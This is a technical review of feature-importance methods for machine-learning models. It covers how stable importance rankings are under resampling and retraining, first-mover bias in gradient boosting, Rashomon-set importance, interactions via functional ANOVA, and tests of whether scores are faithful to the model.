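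The extrapolation mechanism should also occur in most real tables with strongly dependent features, because it follows from how trees assign cases to leaves, but the size of the error may differ. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used only continuous normal features in separate pairs, with no missing values or categories, while real features often form large groups with irregular relationships. Small differences between models in such a study are a poor basis for choosing one. Analysts can run a more realistic test by keeping the actual feature table, generating only the outcome from a known formula, and checking whether the importance score they plan to use recovers that formula.

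Disagreements between importance measures are hard to interpret when the correct ranking is unknown, as in Hooker and Mentch's analysis of real bicycle rentals. They trained a forest to predict hourly rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance but low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. Extrapolation may have inflated the ordinary score. But the data also contain a "feels-like" temperature, which could replace the measured one after retraining, so dilution would produce the same disagreement. Removing both temperatures together and retraining would show how much the forest's accuracy depends on temperature.

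## Whether a ranking survives resampling and retraining

An importance ranking can change between two analyses for four reasons. The data may differ because the analyst collected new cases or split the old ones differently. Training may have used a new random seed, which changes, for example, the candidate features at each node of a random forest. The analyst may have picked a different model that predicts about equally well. Or the score calculation may itself be random, as with the shuffle in permutation importance.

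This last kind of error can be noticeable even when nothing else changes. LIME, a local method, fits a simple model to the predictions for randomly altered copies of a case. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) ran LIME twice on the same model, and the two feature orderings agreed at 0.944, where 1 is perfect agreement. More computation reduces this error, but not the error from the other three sources.

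Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, measured how much feature-importance scores varied with the data set and with the training seed. They used simulated data in which groups of features had a correlation of 0.9, and calculated the mean absolute SHAP of a tuned boosted model for each of the 49 combinations of seven data sets and seven seeds. The data set accounted for 37.6% of the variation in the scores and the seed for 40.6%. The rest came from the interaction of the two and other noise. Retraining on the same data would therefore have changed the scores about as much as collecting new data.

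Most studies change several things at once. A new random split into training and test data changes the training cases and often the seed too, so the results show how much a ranking changes but not which of these differences caused it.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose a model has eight features, and the first training run ranks them A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H. A second run gives B, D, A, C, E, F, G, H, and a third gives A, B, C, H, G, F, E, D.

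Spearman correlation compares each feature's positions in the two rankings. If d is the difference between a feature's two positions and n is the number of features, then

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Between the first two runs, A and D each move two places, and B and C each move one. The sum of d² is 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/504 = 0.88.

Kendall's tau is the number of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The second run reverses three of the 28 pairs (A and B, A and D, C and D), so tau is (25 − 3)/28 = 0.79.

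The other two measures use only the top k places. Top-k Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one of them. With k = 3, the lists (A, B, C) and (B, D, A) share two features out of four, which gives 0.5. Average overlap also depends on the order within the lists. It is the average of the shares of features in common in the top one, the top two and so on up to k. For the same two lists, these shares are 0, 1/2 and 2/3, which gives an average of 0.39.

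| Measure | First and second run | First and third run |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Top-3 Jaccard overlap | 0.50 | 1 |
| Average overlap, top 3 | 0.39 | 1 |

The third run keeps the top three features in the same order and reverses the other five. Its agreement with the first run is much lower than the second run's on the first two measures, but perfect on the last two.

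The measures also have different baselines. Two random rankings of p features have an expected correlation of 0, but their expected average overlap to depth k is (k + 1)/(2p). For the top five features, that is 0.43 when there are seven features and nearly 0 when there are 13,000. An average overlap of 0.5 is therefore only slightly above chance with seven features but far above it with 13,000.

### How stable rankings are on real data

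In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested 14 ways of scoring features in classification and regression. These included coefficients of linear models, the built-in scores of trees, forests and boosted trees, permutation importance, Shapley values and several scores made for neural networks. They summed local scores over the training cases to get global ones. The public data sets ranged from 7 features to more than 13,000. For each combination of method and data set, they split the data at random 100 times, retrained the model each time and compared the top features across splits.

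Repeats of the same method generally agreed poorly, and they agreed less for classification than for regression. They also agreed less than the models' predictions did. On one genetic data set, permutation importance with a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method stayed below 0.3. No method was the most stable on all the data sets. Different methods applied to the same data also agreed poorly, although scores from similar models, such as two linear ones, agreed better. Some disagreement between methods is not an error, because the scores measure different things.

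Gan and colleagues also checked whether more accurate models have more stable rankings. Within most data sets, the methods' accuracy was not significantly related to their stability. There were two exceptions, and in one of them the relationship was due to neural networks that were both very inaccurate and very unstable. Across data sets, no method's accuracy was significantly related to its stability either.

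Accuracy and stability may still be related. These comparisons could have missed a relationship because most methods had similar accuracy on a given data set, and the comparison across data sets had few points for each method and a strict correction for multiple tests. The result does show that good accuracy does not guarantee a stable ranking. *Reliability-Oriented Evaluation of Explanation Signals under Real and Synthetic Stress Tests* also found that global importance can become less reliable while predictions remain accurate.

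Some rankings are very stable. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) ranked features that predict whether students answer questions correctly on a tutoring platform. On the platform's 2012 data, the SHAP rankings from different parts of the data had an average Spearman correlation of at least 0.992, and those from different seeds were identical.

A ranking is stable when the gaps between scores are large compared with how much the scores vary. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) gives random forest importances over 100 random splits. On one data set of school students, the top feature averaged 0.193 with a standard deviation of 0.015, and the next averaged 0.068, so the top feature's rank was stable. But three lower-ranked features all averaged 0.036, with standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.007, so their order depends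 on the random split. On a smaller data set, the importances of the top ten features had standard deviations between 18% and 41% of their averages.

### How the choice of measure reversed a result

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether shipments of medical supplies went by air or by land and sea, using a dataset of 5,964 shipments with 47 features. For each model, they calculated mean absolute SHAP values in 20 replications, each with a new data split and random seed, and compared all 190 pairs of rankings.

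Over all 47 features, logistic regression had the most stable ranking, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.917, while the random forest and the boosted trees averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. For the top five features, the tree ensembles were the most stable, with Jaccard overlaps of 0.80 for the boosted trees and 0.76 for the forest, compared with 0.38 for the baseline neural network. Two lists of five have an overlap of 0.67 if they share four features and 0.25 if they share two, so the ensembles typically kept four or five of their top five features and the network kept two or three.

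Balfaqih and Arief explain the reversal by the long tail of features that the ensembles hardly use. Spearman correlation gives a swap between places 30 and 40 the same weight as one between places 1 and 11, and the scores in the tail are so close to zero that small errors reorder them. The study's design probably adds to this. Of the 47 features, 38 indicate the destination country, and 14 of those countries have fewer than 20 shipments each. Each replication calculated SHAP values for only 100 shipments, so it would usually include no shipments to a particular one of those 14 countries.

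A high Spearman correlation can also hide instability. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between full SHAP rankings from different parts of three data sets. Within one family of 7 to 12 related features, the correlations were only 0.57 to 0.66, because features built from the same measurements kept swapping ranks. In the full ranking, the large differences between important and unimportant features mask these swaps.

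In the freight study, this also happened between models. The full rankings of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.83, because most features had little importance in every model, but their top fives had an average overlap of only 0.44. Destinations and product groups accounted for much of the importance in the linear model and the smaller networks, while quantity, price, weight and value mattered more in the ensembles and the largest network. The models' accuracies were all between 83.3% and 86.8%.

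Balfaqih and Arief checked that these were real differences between the models. Replacing a model's five top-ranked features with their average values changed its predicted probabilities by an average of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. A manager who asks what decides the mode of transport would still get a different answer from each type of model.

### First-mover bias

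Caraker and colleagues argue that gradient boosting favours whichever of several correlated features it happens to use first, which they call first-mover bias. The features carry nearly the same signal, so tiny differences decide the first split. The same feature then predicts the remaining errors slightly better than the others do, so later trees, which are fitted to those errors, split on it again, and it ends up with most of the group's importance. With another seed, another feature in the group would have ranked highest.

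However, the first feature chosen does not always fit the remaining errors best. Suppose the outcome is X1 + X2, the two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. At each step, the algorithm fits a straight line to one feature and adds a tenth of that line to the model. Both features start with a covariance of 1.9 with the outcome. After a step on X1, the covariance of the remaining error is 1.71 with X1 and 1.73 with X2, so the next step would use X2 and the two features would receive similar credit. Whether the first feature keeps its lead must depend on the details of the trees and the data, so the experiments are better evidence here than the theoretical argument.

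Caraker and colleagues simulated 5,000 cases with 50 features in ten groups of five. The outcome was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise. They compared four ways of getting a SHAP ranking:

- the best of 30 tuned boosted models, which is close to common practice
- one very large boosted model with about 15,000 trees
- an average over 30 models that differ only in their seeds
- DASH, their own method, which trains 200 models with random settings, keeps those that predict nearly as well as the best, selects up to 30 that use the features in different ways and averages their SHAP values

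The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from 50 repetitions, each with new data.

| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| One very large model | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Average over seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

The very large model did worst, although it had about as many trees as all the DASH models combined. Caraker and colleagues take this as evidence that building trees in one long sequence causes the instability. But the large model was also the least stable with uncorrelated features, and it predicted worse than the others throughout, so part of the gap must have another cause. Averaging would also reduce random variation from any source.

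A more direct test varied only the number of trees. Among five equally important features, the top feature's share of the credit grew steadily as trees were added to a single model. That share stayed flat when the same number of trees was split among independent models whose importance scores were averaged. This supports the claim that long sequences of trees concentrate credit, at least for this kind of data.

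The differences in the table look small because Spearman correlation covers all 50 features. At a correlation of 0.9, the overlap between top-five lists was 0.922 for the average over seeds and 0.863 for DASH, but only about 0.55 for the best single model.

On real data, the benefit depended on how strongly the features were correlated. In a breast cancer data set where 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9, the best single model had a stability of 0.376, compared with 0.862 for the average over seeds and 0.925 for DASH. In California house-price data, where correlations are milder, the values were 0.969, 0.977 and 0.978. These tests retrained the models on a fixed split, so they leave out the variation new data would add.

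Averaging helped less when the simulated outcome included curves and interactions. At a correlation of 0.9, stability was 0.887 for DASH, 0.857 for the average over seeds and 0.811 for the best single model. Caraker and colleagues suggest that the models then differ in the interactions they learn as well as in which of several similar features they use.

Averaging also leaves most of the uncertainty that comes from the data. In the experiment with 49 combinations, DASH reduced the variation due to the training seed by 86%, but the variation due to the data set by only 31%. Agreement among 30 retrained models is therefore weak evidence that a new sample would give the same ranking.

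### How often correlated features change places

In their paper on the impossibility theorem, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the seed, and compared how the models ranked every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. A pair's flip rate is the share of models that rank it in the less common order. They counted a data set as unstable if any of these pairs had a flip rate above 10%, which means at least 3 of the 20 models.

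By this standard, rankings were unstable on 52 of the 77 data sets (68%), with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 77%. They were unstable on 35% of data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest. Changing the models' settings on eight of the data sets gave instability rates between 50% and 75%.

Twenty models is a small sample for estimating a flip rate. The paper gives the survey's statistical power, its chance of detecting an unstable pair, as about 60% in one place and 32% in another. Both numbers can be correct for pairs with different flip rates. The chance that at least 3 of 20 models disagree with the others is 32% if the true flip rate is 10%, and 60% if it is 15%.

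Caraker and colleagues conclude that 68% is a conservative lower bound, but the figure could also be too high. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has an 8% chance of crossing the threshold. If a data set had 20 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of at least one crossing it would be 79%. This may explain part of the difference between small and large tables. The survey also counts a flip between two features that hardly matter the same as one at the top of the ranking. Its data sets come mainly from a benchmark collection and may not resemble the tables that companies and hospitals use.

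The survey establishes that order flips are common among correlated features and can involve the most important ones. In 50 models of the breast cancer data, worst perimeter and worst area, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48%.

### Importance across all the good models

Retraining samples only the models that one algorithm tends to produce. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, consider the whole Rashomon set, here every model in a chosen class whose error is within a fixed margin of a reference model's. They measure a model's reliance on a feature by a version of permutation importance that takes a ratio instead of a difference:

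model reliance = error with the feature shuffled / error with the feature intact

A reliance of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference. The lowest and highest reliance in the Rashomon set form a range that Fisher and colleagues call model class reliance.

In the earlier example, the outcome is X1 plus noise with a variance of 1, and X2 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1. The best linear model has a reliance of 3 on X1 and 1 on X2. Across all linear models whose error is at most 5% higher, reliance ranges from 1.5 to 5.1 on X1 and from about 1.0 to 1.4 on X2. The model 0.5 · X1 + 0.5 · X2 has an error of 1.05, which rises to 1.60 when X1 is shuffled, so its reliance on X1 is 1.5. The model 1.5 · X1 − 0.5 · X2 has the same error but a reliance on X1 of 5.1.

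These ranges do not overlap, so every model in the set relies more on X1. If they did overlap, the order might still be the same in every model, because the lowest reliance on one feature and the highest on the other may come from different models. The ranges also depend on the analyst's choice of margin and model class.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They could not inspect the formula, so they looked at models that predict the score fairly well. None of these models relied mainly on race, sex or possible stand-ins for them. This result applies to COMPAS itself only if at least one of those models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

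The Rashomon set can change with the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from a simulated data set of 124 cases and found every good sparse decision tree for each sample. The number of trees ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. One feature's importance, where 0 means no importance, ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. A researcher with only the second sample would have concluded that every good model needs the feature, even though the first suggested that good models can do without it.

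They combine the two sources of variation. For each bootstrap sample, they find the Rashomon set and calculate the distribution of a feature's importance within it. They then average these distributions, giving each sample equal weight. If a feature is unused in 20% of the good models for one sample and 80% for another, the combined share is 50%, even if the second sample has a thousand times as many good models.

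In four simulations with known formulas, the new method separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. Four simpler methods did too, including impurity and permutation importance from random forests with the median taken over 500 bootstrap samples. The new method was better at describing uncertainty. Its intervals, calculated from one data set, contained the feature importance given by the true formula on new data sets 95% of the time, whereas each of the simpler methods missed it almost every time for at least one feature.

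The theoretical guarantee assumes that models whose errors are similar to those of the true process also have similar importances. Features that are exact copies, such as x and z in the earlier example, break this assumption, because the models 3x and 3z have the same errors but the first gives all the importance to x and the second gives it all to z.

Donnelly and colleagues also used the method to look for genes associated with high HIV activity in infected cells. The top gene, which earlier research had not linked to HIV, had positive importance in 78.4% of the combined distribution. This figure is a weighted share of good models, not the probability that the gene matters. The cells came from only two donors, so resampling them shows how the result might vary with other cells from these two people, but not with cells from other people.

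The main practical limit is that this requires finding the whole Rashomon set. At the time, this was possible for sparse decision trees and linear models, but not for forests or boosted trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the best trees in order and shows that a small number may be enough. On a bank data set, the feature ranking from the best 10,000 trees had a Kendall's tau of −0.22 with the ranking from the single best tree and 0.64 with the ranking from the best 100. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does something similar for sparse linear models with up to 1,000 features. In one simulation, the best model it found used a neighbour of one of the true features, and the wider set gave the neighbour and the true feature similar scores.

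*CASHomon Sets* (2026) covers several types of model at once. On one of its tasks, the margin was so loose that a Rashomon set of trees included some that predicted worse than a constant, and these trees gave certain features negative importance. A range that includes such models is a poor guide to what good models do. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) deliberately loosens the margin to allow for relevant features that nobody measured.

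### Intervals for ranks

A simpler way to express uncertainty is to give each feature a range of ranks, such as third to sixth. One can build these ranges by testing the difference in importance between every pair of features. Among five features, if one scores significantly higher than feature j and two score significantly lower, j ranks second or third. For all the ranges to hold at once, the tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, describe a 2024 method by Neuhof and Benjamini that produces such simultaneous ranges, and a procedure by Goldwasser and Hooker that tests the order of the top k features. They consider Goldwasser and Hooker's assumption that scores are normal and independent unrealistic for correlated features.

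The meaning of an interval depends on what varies between the repeated scores. Suppose the difference between two features' importance scores averages a tenth of its standard deviation across models retrained on the same data set. A new model would reverse their order 46% of the time. Yet with 1,000 models, the average difference would be more than three standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant. That result applies only to the average over all such models on this data set, and a new data set could change even that average.

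Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, use variation to change the ranking itself. They show that on a cancer data set, three random splits gave three different lists of top genes, although all three models classified the test cases perfectly. Their method draws bootstrap samples, refits the model to each and calculates SHAP values on the cases left out. It then scores each feature by

RoSHAP = (share of runs with a nonzero score) × median² / standard deviation

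where the median is over the nonzero scores. A feature that is always in use, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, gets 50. One with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 gets only 24.

Xiang and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, ten of them relevant. The method put eight of the ten in its top 12 with either 1,000 or 10 bootstrap runs, but the worst-placed relevant feature came 85th with 1,000 runs and 317th with 10. A single SHAP run put five in the top 12 and gave the strongest feature a score of zero. Ten runs were thus far better than one. However, the paper compares the score with single runs, not with a plain average over the same bootstrap samples, so the improvement may come mostly from the repetition rather than the formula. The formula also penalises redundancy. If two strong features carry the same information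 and each model uses only one of them, both lose points because each is missing from half the models.

Chen and colleagues' method, RAMPART, focuses on ranking the most important features correctly. It repeatedly draws a small random set of cases and features, trains a model on it and ranks the features in the set. It then averages these ranks, discards the lower half of the features and repeats the process with the rest, so it uses most of its computation on the features that might rank highest. In simulations with 500 features, ten of them relevant, RAMPART consistently ranked the top features more accurately than impurity importance, permutation importance or SHAP from one model.

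RAMPART provably finds the right order if, among other conditions, the top features have no ties and each comparison is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof requires a number of small models that grows with the cube of the number of features. For 500 features, this is on the order of 100 million models, but the simulations used only 12,000, so the evidence for RAMPART comes mainly from the simulations.

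Drawing few features at a time also changes what the score measures. When each set contains 10 of 500 features, a feature shares its set with any given correlated feature less than 2% of the time. At least in the first round, RAMPART therefore ranks features mostly without their substitutes present, so the score is closer to a measure of unconditional association with the outcome. This removes a source of instability, but the resulting ranking is weak evidence of what a feature adds to the others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong correlation remains a difficulty.

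### Whether an average explains the model in use

Averaging feature importances over retrained models makes a ranking more stable, but the ranking then describes the set of models rather than the one in use. Suppose a lender uses the model 3x, and retraining could equally have produced 3z, where z is a copy of x. The average over both models gives x and z the same importance. This fairly summarizes what the data can support, but it is wrong about the lender's model, in which changing z would never change a decision.

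If two models use the same background data, the average of their SHAP values for a case equals the SHAP value of a model that averages their predictions. DASH averages SHAP values in this way before taking absolute values, so its ranking describes the combined model, here 1.5x + 1.5z. An organisation that wants a stable explanation can deploy the combined model and explain that. Averaging the models' global scores instead does not give the combined model's scores. For example, if a feature raises a prediction by 1 in one model and lowers it by 1 in the other, the two effects cancel in the combined model, but the average of their absolute values is 1.

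Permutation importance does not have this property either. In the four-case example, x scores 22.5 in the model 3x and 0 in the model 3z, for an average of 11.25. In the combined model, it scores only 5.6, because the score depends on the square of the coefficient.

If the organisation keeps its single model, it can still report an average alongside that model's ranking as a warning about which parts of the ranking might change at the next retraining. Model class reliance suits this purpose better than an average, because the deployed model's own reliance lies within the range it gives, as long as the model belongs to the class and predicts well enough.

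### Stable and wrong

A ranking can be stable without being accurate. Sorting features alphabetically, for example, gives the same ranking every time. A biased score, such as impurity importance, can also produce a stable but wrong ranking, because the same bias recurs with each new sample and seed.

Averaging importance scores over repeated runs can make a biased ranking worse. Suppose an irrelevant feature scores 5 on average because of bias, with a standard deviation of 2, while a relevant one scores 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the irrelevant feature ranks higher in 81% of single runs. When scores are averaged over 25 runs, it ranks higher practically every time.

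## How much of an ensemble's predictions a ranking explains

Even an unbiased and perfectly stable ranking can leave out most of what a model does, because it gives only one number per feature, and a feature's effect on the prediction often depends on the values of the other features.

### Different models with the same scores

Two features, x1 and x2, are independent, and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. One model adds them and another multiplies them:

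| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 · x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

If each model predicts its own outcome perfectly, the error before shuffling is 0. Shuffling x1 changes its sign in half the cases on average. Each change of sign moves either model's prediction by 2, so the squared error is 4 in those cases and 2 on average. The same is true of x2, so both features have a permutation importance of 2 in both models. Leave-one-feature-out importance is also the same for both models. Without x1, the best prediction is x2 for the sum and 0 for the product, and each leaves a mean squared error of 1.

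The models behave very differently, though. In the sum, raising x1 from −1 to +1 always raises the prediction by 2. In the product, it raises the prediction by 2 if x2 is +1 and lowers it by 2 if x2 is −1, so the average effect of x1 is zero. The scores can't be used to work out what happens when x1 changes, because they are the same for both models.

Importance scores don't show the direction or shape of a feature's effect either. The model x1 − x2 has the same importances as x1 + x2. If x1 follows a standard normal distribution, the models x1 and x1²/√2 both give it a permutation importance of 2, but the first model's predictions rise steadily with x1, while the second's are lowest at x1 = 0. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, notes that Sobol indices, a related family of scores, rank features well but do not show in which direction a feature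 pushes the output.

Differences between groups of cases can also disappear. Suppose 5% of cases carry a flag, such as a rare diagnosis, and x1 and x2 are independent standard normal features. The model predicts x1 for cases without the flag and 4 · x2 for cases with it. If the model is exactly right, the permutation importances are:

- x1: shuffling affects the 95% of cases without the flag, with an average squared change of 2, which gives 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.
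- the flag: shuffling changes it in 9.5% of cases, where x1 and 4 · x2 replace each other, with an average squared difference of 1 + 16 = 17. This gives 0.095 × 17 = 1.62.
- x2: shuffling affects the 5% of cases with the flag, with an average squared change of 16 × 2 = 32, which gives 0.05 × 32 = 1.6.

The top feature, x1, plays no part in any flagged prediction. The ranking is correct for the whole population, but a doctor who told a flagged patient that x1 mattered most would be wrong. Mean absolute SHAP puts x1 even further ahead, at 0.76 against 0.16 for each of the others, because it doesn't square the large but rare effects of x2.

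### Splitting a model into single-feature and joint parts

Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) shows what the scores leave out. It writes a model as a constant, plus one part for each feature, one for each pair of features, one for each group of three, and so on. For independent features, the parts come from averages of the prediction:

constant = E(f)

f1(x1) = E(f given x1) − constant

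f12(x1, x2) = E(f given x1 and x2) − f1(x1) − f2(x2) − constant

For larger groups, each joint part also contains only what the smaller parts cannot express. The sum model has only the single-feature parts x1 and x2, while the product model has only the joint part x1 · x2.

With the flag written as g, which is 1 for flagged cases and 0 for the rest, the flag model is (1 − g) · x1 + 4g · x2. It splits as follows:

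| Part | Formula | Variance | Share of the predictions' variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 0.95 · x1 | 0.9025 | 52% |
| x2 alone | 0.2 · x2 | 0.04 | 2% |
| Flag alone | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| x1 and flag | (0.05 − g) · x1 | 0.0475 | 3% |
| x2 and flag | 4 · (g − 0.05) · x2 | 0.76 | 43% |

When features are independent, the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the predictions, here 1.75. For a model that fits perfectly, a feature's permutation importance is twice the combined variance of all the parts that contain it. For x2, that is 2 × (0.04 + 0.76) = 1.6, as before. Permutation importance therefore counts a joint part in full for every feature involved, whereas a SHAP value splits it equally among those features (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026, *Generalized Functional ANOVA*). Under either rule, a reader cannot recover the parts from the features' totals.

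Permutation importance counts the parts of a prediction that depend on several features jointly more than once, so a feature's share of the total importance is not the share of the predictions' variance that it explains. In the flag model, x1 and the flag together account for 69% of the total permutation importance. The best rule based on only those two features explains 54% of the variance of the predictions, two percentage points more than the best rule based on x1 alone.

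Reporting two Sobol indices for each feature would help. The first-order index is the variance of the feature's own part divided by the variance of the predictions. The total index also includes every joint part that contains the feature. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) shows that permutation importance and functional ANOVA importance reduce to the same underlying quantities when a model reproduces the true function exactly. Each feature's first-order and total indices are both 0.5 in the sum model, but 0 and 1 in the product model. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses the same product to show that an interaction appears as a gap between the two indices. The gap does not identify the other feature in the interaction. The flag has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.46, but readers cannot tell from either index that nearly all of the total comes from the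 flag's interaction with x2.

*Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) points out that when features are correlated, the parts of the split overlap, so an interaction can contribute a negative amount and the indices become ambiguous as measures of importance. The usual generalisation requires each joint part to be uncorrelated with anything that a smaller set of the same features could produce. This still gives a unique split under mild conditions, but estimating it from data was long impractical. In *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, Bénard (2025) estimates it for tree ensembles by using the fact that each tree's predictions are constant within rectangular cells. Bénard also finds that TreeSHAP, the common fast method for computing SHAP values in trees, implies a similar but noisier split that can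 mix single-feature effects with interactions.

Functions of one or two features can often reproduce most of the variation in an ensemble's predictions. Ferrere and colleagues fitted boosted trees to six public data sets with 8 to 81 features, then tried to reproduce the predictions from single-feature functions, adding pairs where needed. They recovered between 85% and 92% of the variance of the predictions. Single-feature functions alone recovered 91% for census income and 86% for the critical temperature of superconductors. A few plotted curves and surfaces can therefore describe most of what such a model does. This result doesn't justify trusting rankings, because a ranking discards the curves and keeps only their order of importance. The missing 8% to 15% could also be concentrated in a small group of cases, with large errors for a few people.

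### Tests of faithfulness to the model

Researchers have tried several ways to check whether scores describe the model itself. One is to use a function simple enough that its sensitivities are known exactly. Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, in *Assessing the Fidelity of Explanations with Global Sensitivity Analysis*, used two functions of four normal features:

y = 2 · x1 + 3 · x2 + x3 + x4

y = 2 · x1 + 3 · x2 + x3 · x4

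Smith and colleagues generated 1,000 cases from each formula, with x1 and x2 either independent or perfectly correlated, and trained a random forest on them. They defined a score's fidelity as 1 minus its absolute distance from the exact Shapley value, after rescaling. Replacing the sum x3 + x4 with the product x3 × x4 lowered fidelity more than the correlation did. Smith and colleagues therefore urge caution in using SHAP and LIME when a model has correlated features or interactions. The forest's impurity and permutation scores had consistently high fidelity, exceptionally so when there was both a correlation and an interaction.

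That result is more favourable to the classic forest scores than most of the simulations of bias and correlation. The test was easy for them in one respect, because all four features were continuous and relevant, which left no irrelevant features with many values to overrate. A fidelity below 1 can also reflect a different definition of importance rather than a mistake. Permutation importance counts x3 · x4 in full for both features, whereas Shapley values split it between them. Even perfect fidelity here means only that the four numbers are right. Shapley values give x3 and x4 equal credit for their product but don't show that the model multiplies them.

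The second kind of test removes features from the fitted model in order of importance and measures how the predictions change. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) analyse a version that starts from one case and switches its features, one at a time, to the values of a baseline case. If the order is good, the prediction moves quickly, so the area between its path and a straight line from start to finish is large. In their comparison using house price and particle physics data, a sampling version of SHAP gave the best orders overall.

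Interactions complicate this test as well. Suppose the model is 2 · x1 + 3 · x2 · x3, every feature is 1, and the baseline is 0. The Shapley values are 2 for x1 and 1.5 each for x2 and x3. Deleting the features in that order takes the prediction from 5 to 3, then 0 and 0. Deleting x2 first and x1 second lowers it faster, to 2, then 0 and 0, because setting either x2 or x3 to 0 removes the whole product. Hama and colleagues prove that the Shapley order is always best for additive models and for increasing functions of them, such as logistic regression, but not in general.

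The result also depends on the baseline. In the product model, moving from (+1, +1) to (−1, −1) one feature at a time takes the prediction from 1 to −1 and back to 1, so replacing both features seems to have changed nothing. With the average value of 0 as the baseline, the prediction falls to 0 at the first step and stays there. Partly replaced cases can also be unlike any in the training data, so the model again has to extrapolate.

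A global ranking can pass a deletion test and still be wrong for a whole group. In the flag model, the mean squared change in predictions is 0.95 when x1 is set to its average, 0.85 when the flag is removed from every case, and 0.8 when x2 is set to its average. The permutation ranking has the same order, so it passes. But for flagged cases, setting x1 to its average doesn't change the predictions, even though the ranking puts x1 first.

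### Why retraining tests the data more than the model

The remaining test, remove-and-retrain, deletes the top-ranked features and trains a new model on the rest. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it for image classifiers, to avoid judging a model on altered inputs unlike those it was trained on. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted features contained information that the others could not replace. If it does not fall, the deleted features may have been useless, the new model may have been unable to use them even if they had been kept, or the remaining features may contain the same information.

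The last possibility shows why remove-and-retrain is a poor test of faithfulness. If the model is again 3x and z is an exact copy of x, a ranking with x first and z last describes the model perfectly. But once x is deleted, the retrained model learns 3z and is just as accurate, so the ranking appears to fail. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains in terms of information theory that the accuracy a retrained model can reach depends on how much information the altered data still contain about the outcome. The original model affects the result only through the choice of which features to delete. Remove-and-retrain is therefore a reasonable way to check whether a ranking finds useful information in the data, but it can reject a correct description of a model.

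### Scores for individual cases

If one ranking cannot fit every case, local scores can rank the features separately for each, but they do not always isolate what matters for a particular prediction. For example, the model predicts 4 for a flagged case with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. The interventional SHAP values are 0.95 for x1, 2.1 for x2 and 0.95 for the flag. Changing x1 would not change this prediction, yet x1 gets as much credit as the flag. This is because SHAP averages over the orders in which the features could become known, and learning x1 before the flag changes the expected prediction.

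*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) uses the structure of the trees to score features for single cases. It applies the penalised regression behind MDI+, which has columns for splits and for the original features. To score a feature, it multiplies the case's value in each of that feature's columns by the column's coefficient, adds up the results, and averages the totals over the trees. A split's column is zero for any case that doesn't reach that split. In the flag model, splits on x1 below the unflagged branch would therefore add nothing to x1's score for a flagged case. But the column for x1 itself applies to every case, so x1 could still get some credit.

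They compared the method with LIME, TreeSHAP and an older local version of impurity importance on 12 public data sets. In each training case, they kept the features that a method ranked highest for that case and replaced the rest with their averages. They then retrained a forest on the altered cases and measured its accuracy on unaltered test cases. The table gives each method's average rank across the data sets, where 1 is best.

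| Method | Top 10% of features kept | Top 40% of features kept |
|---|---|---|
| Local MDI+ | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| LIME | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| TreeSHAP | 2.83 | 3.08 |
| Local impurity importance | 3.75 | 3.50 |

The top features for each case under Local MDI+ were also the most consistent across five forests with different random seeds. In a simulation where the relevant features were strongly correlated with irrelevant ones, it was the only one of the four methods that kept ranking the relevant features highest.

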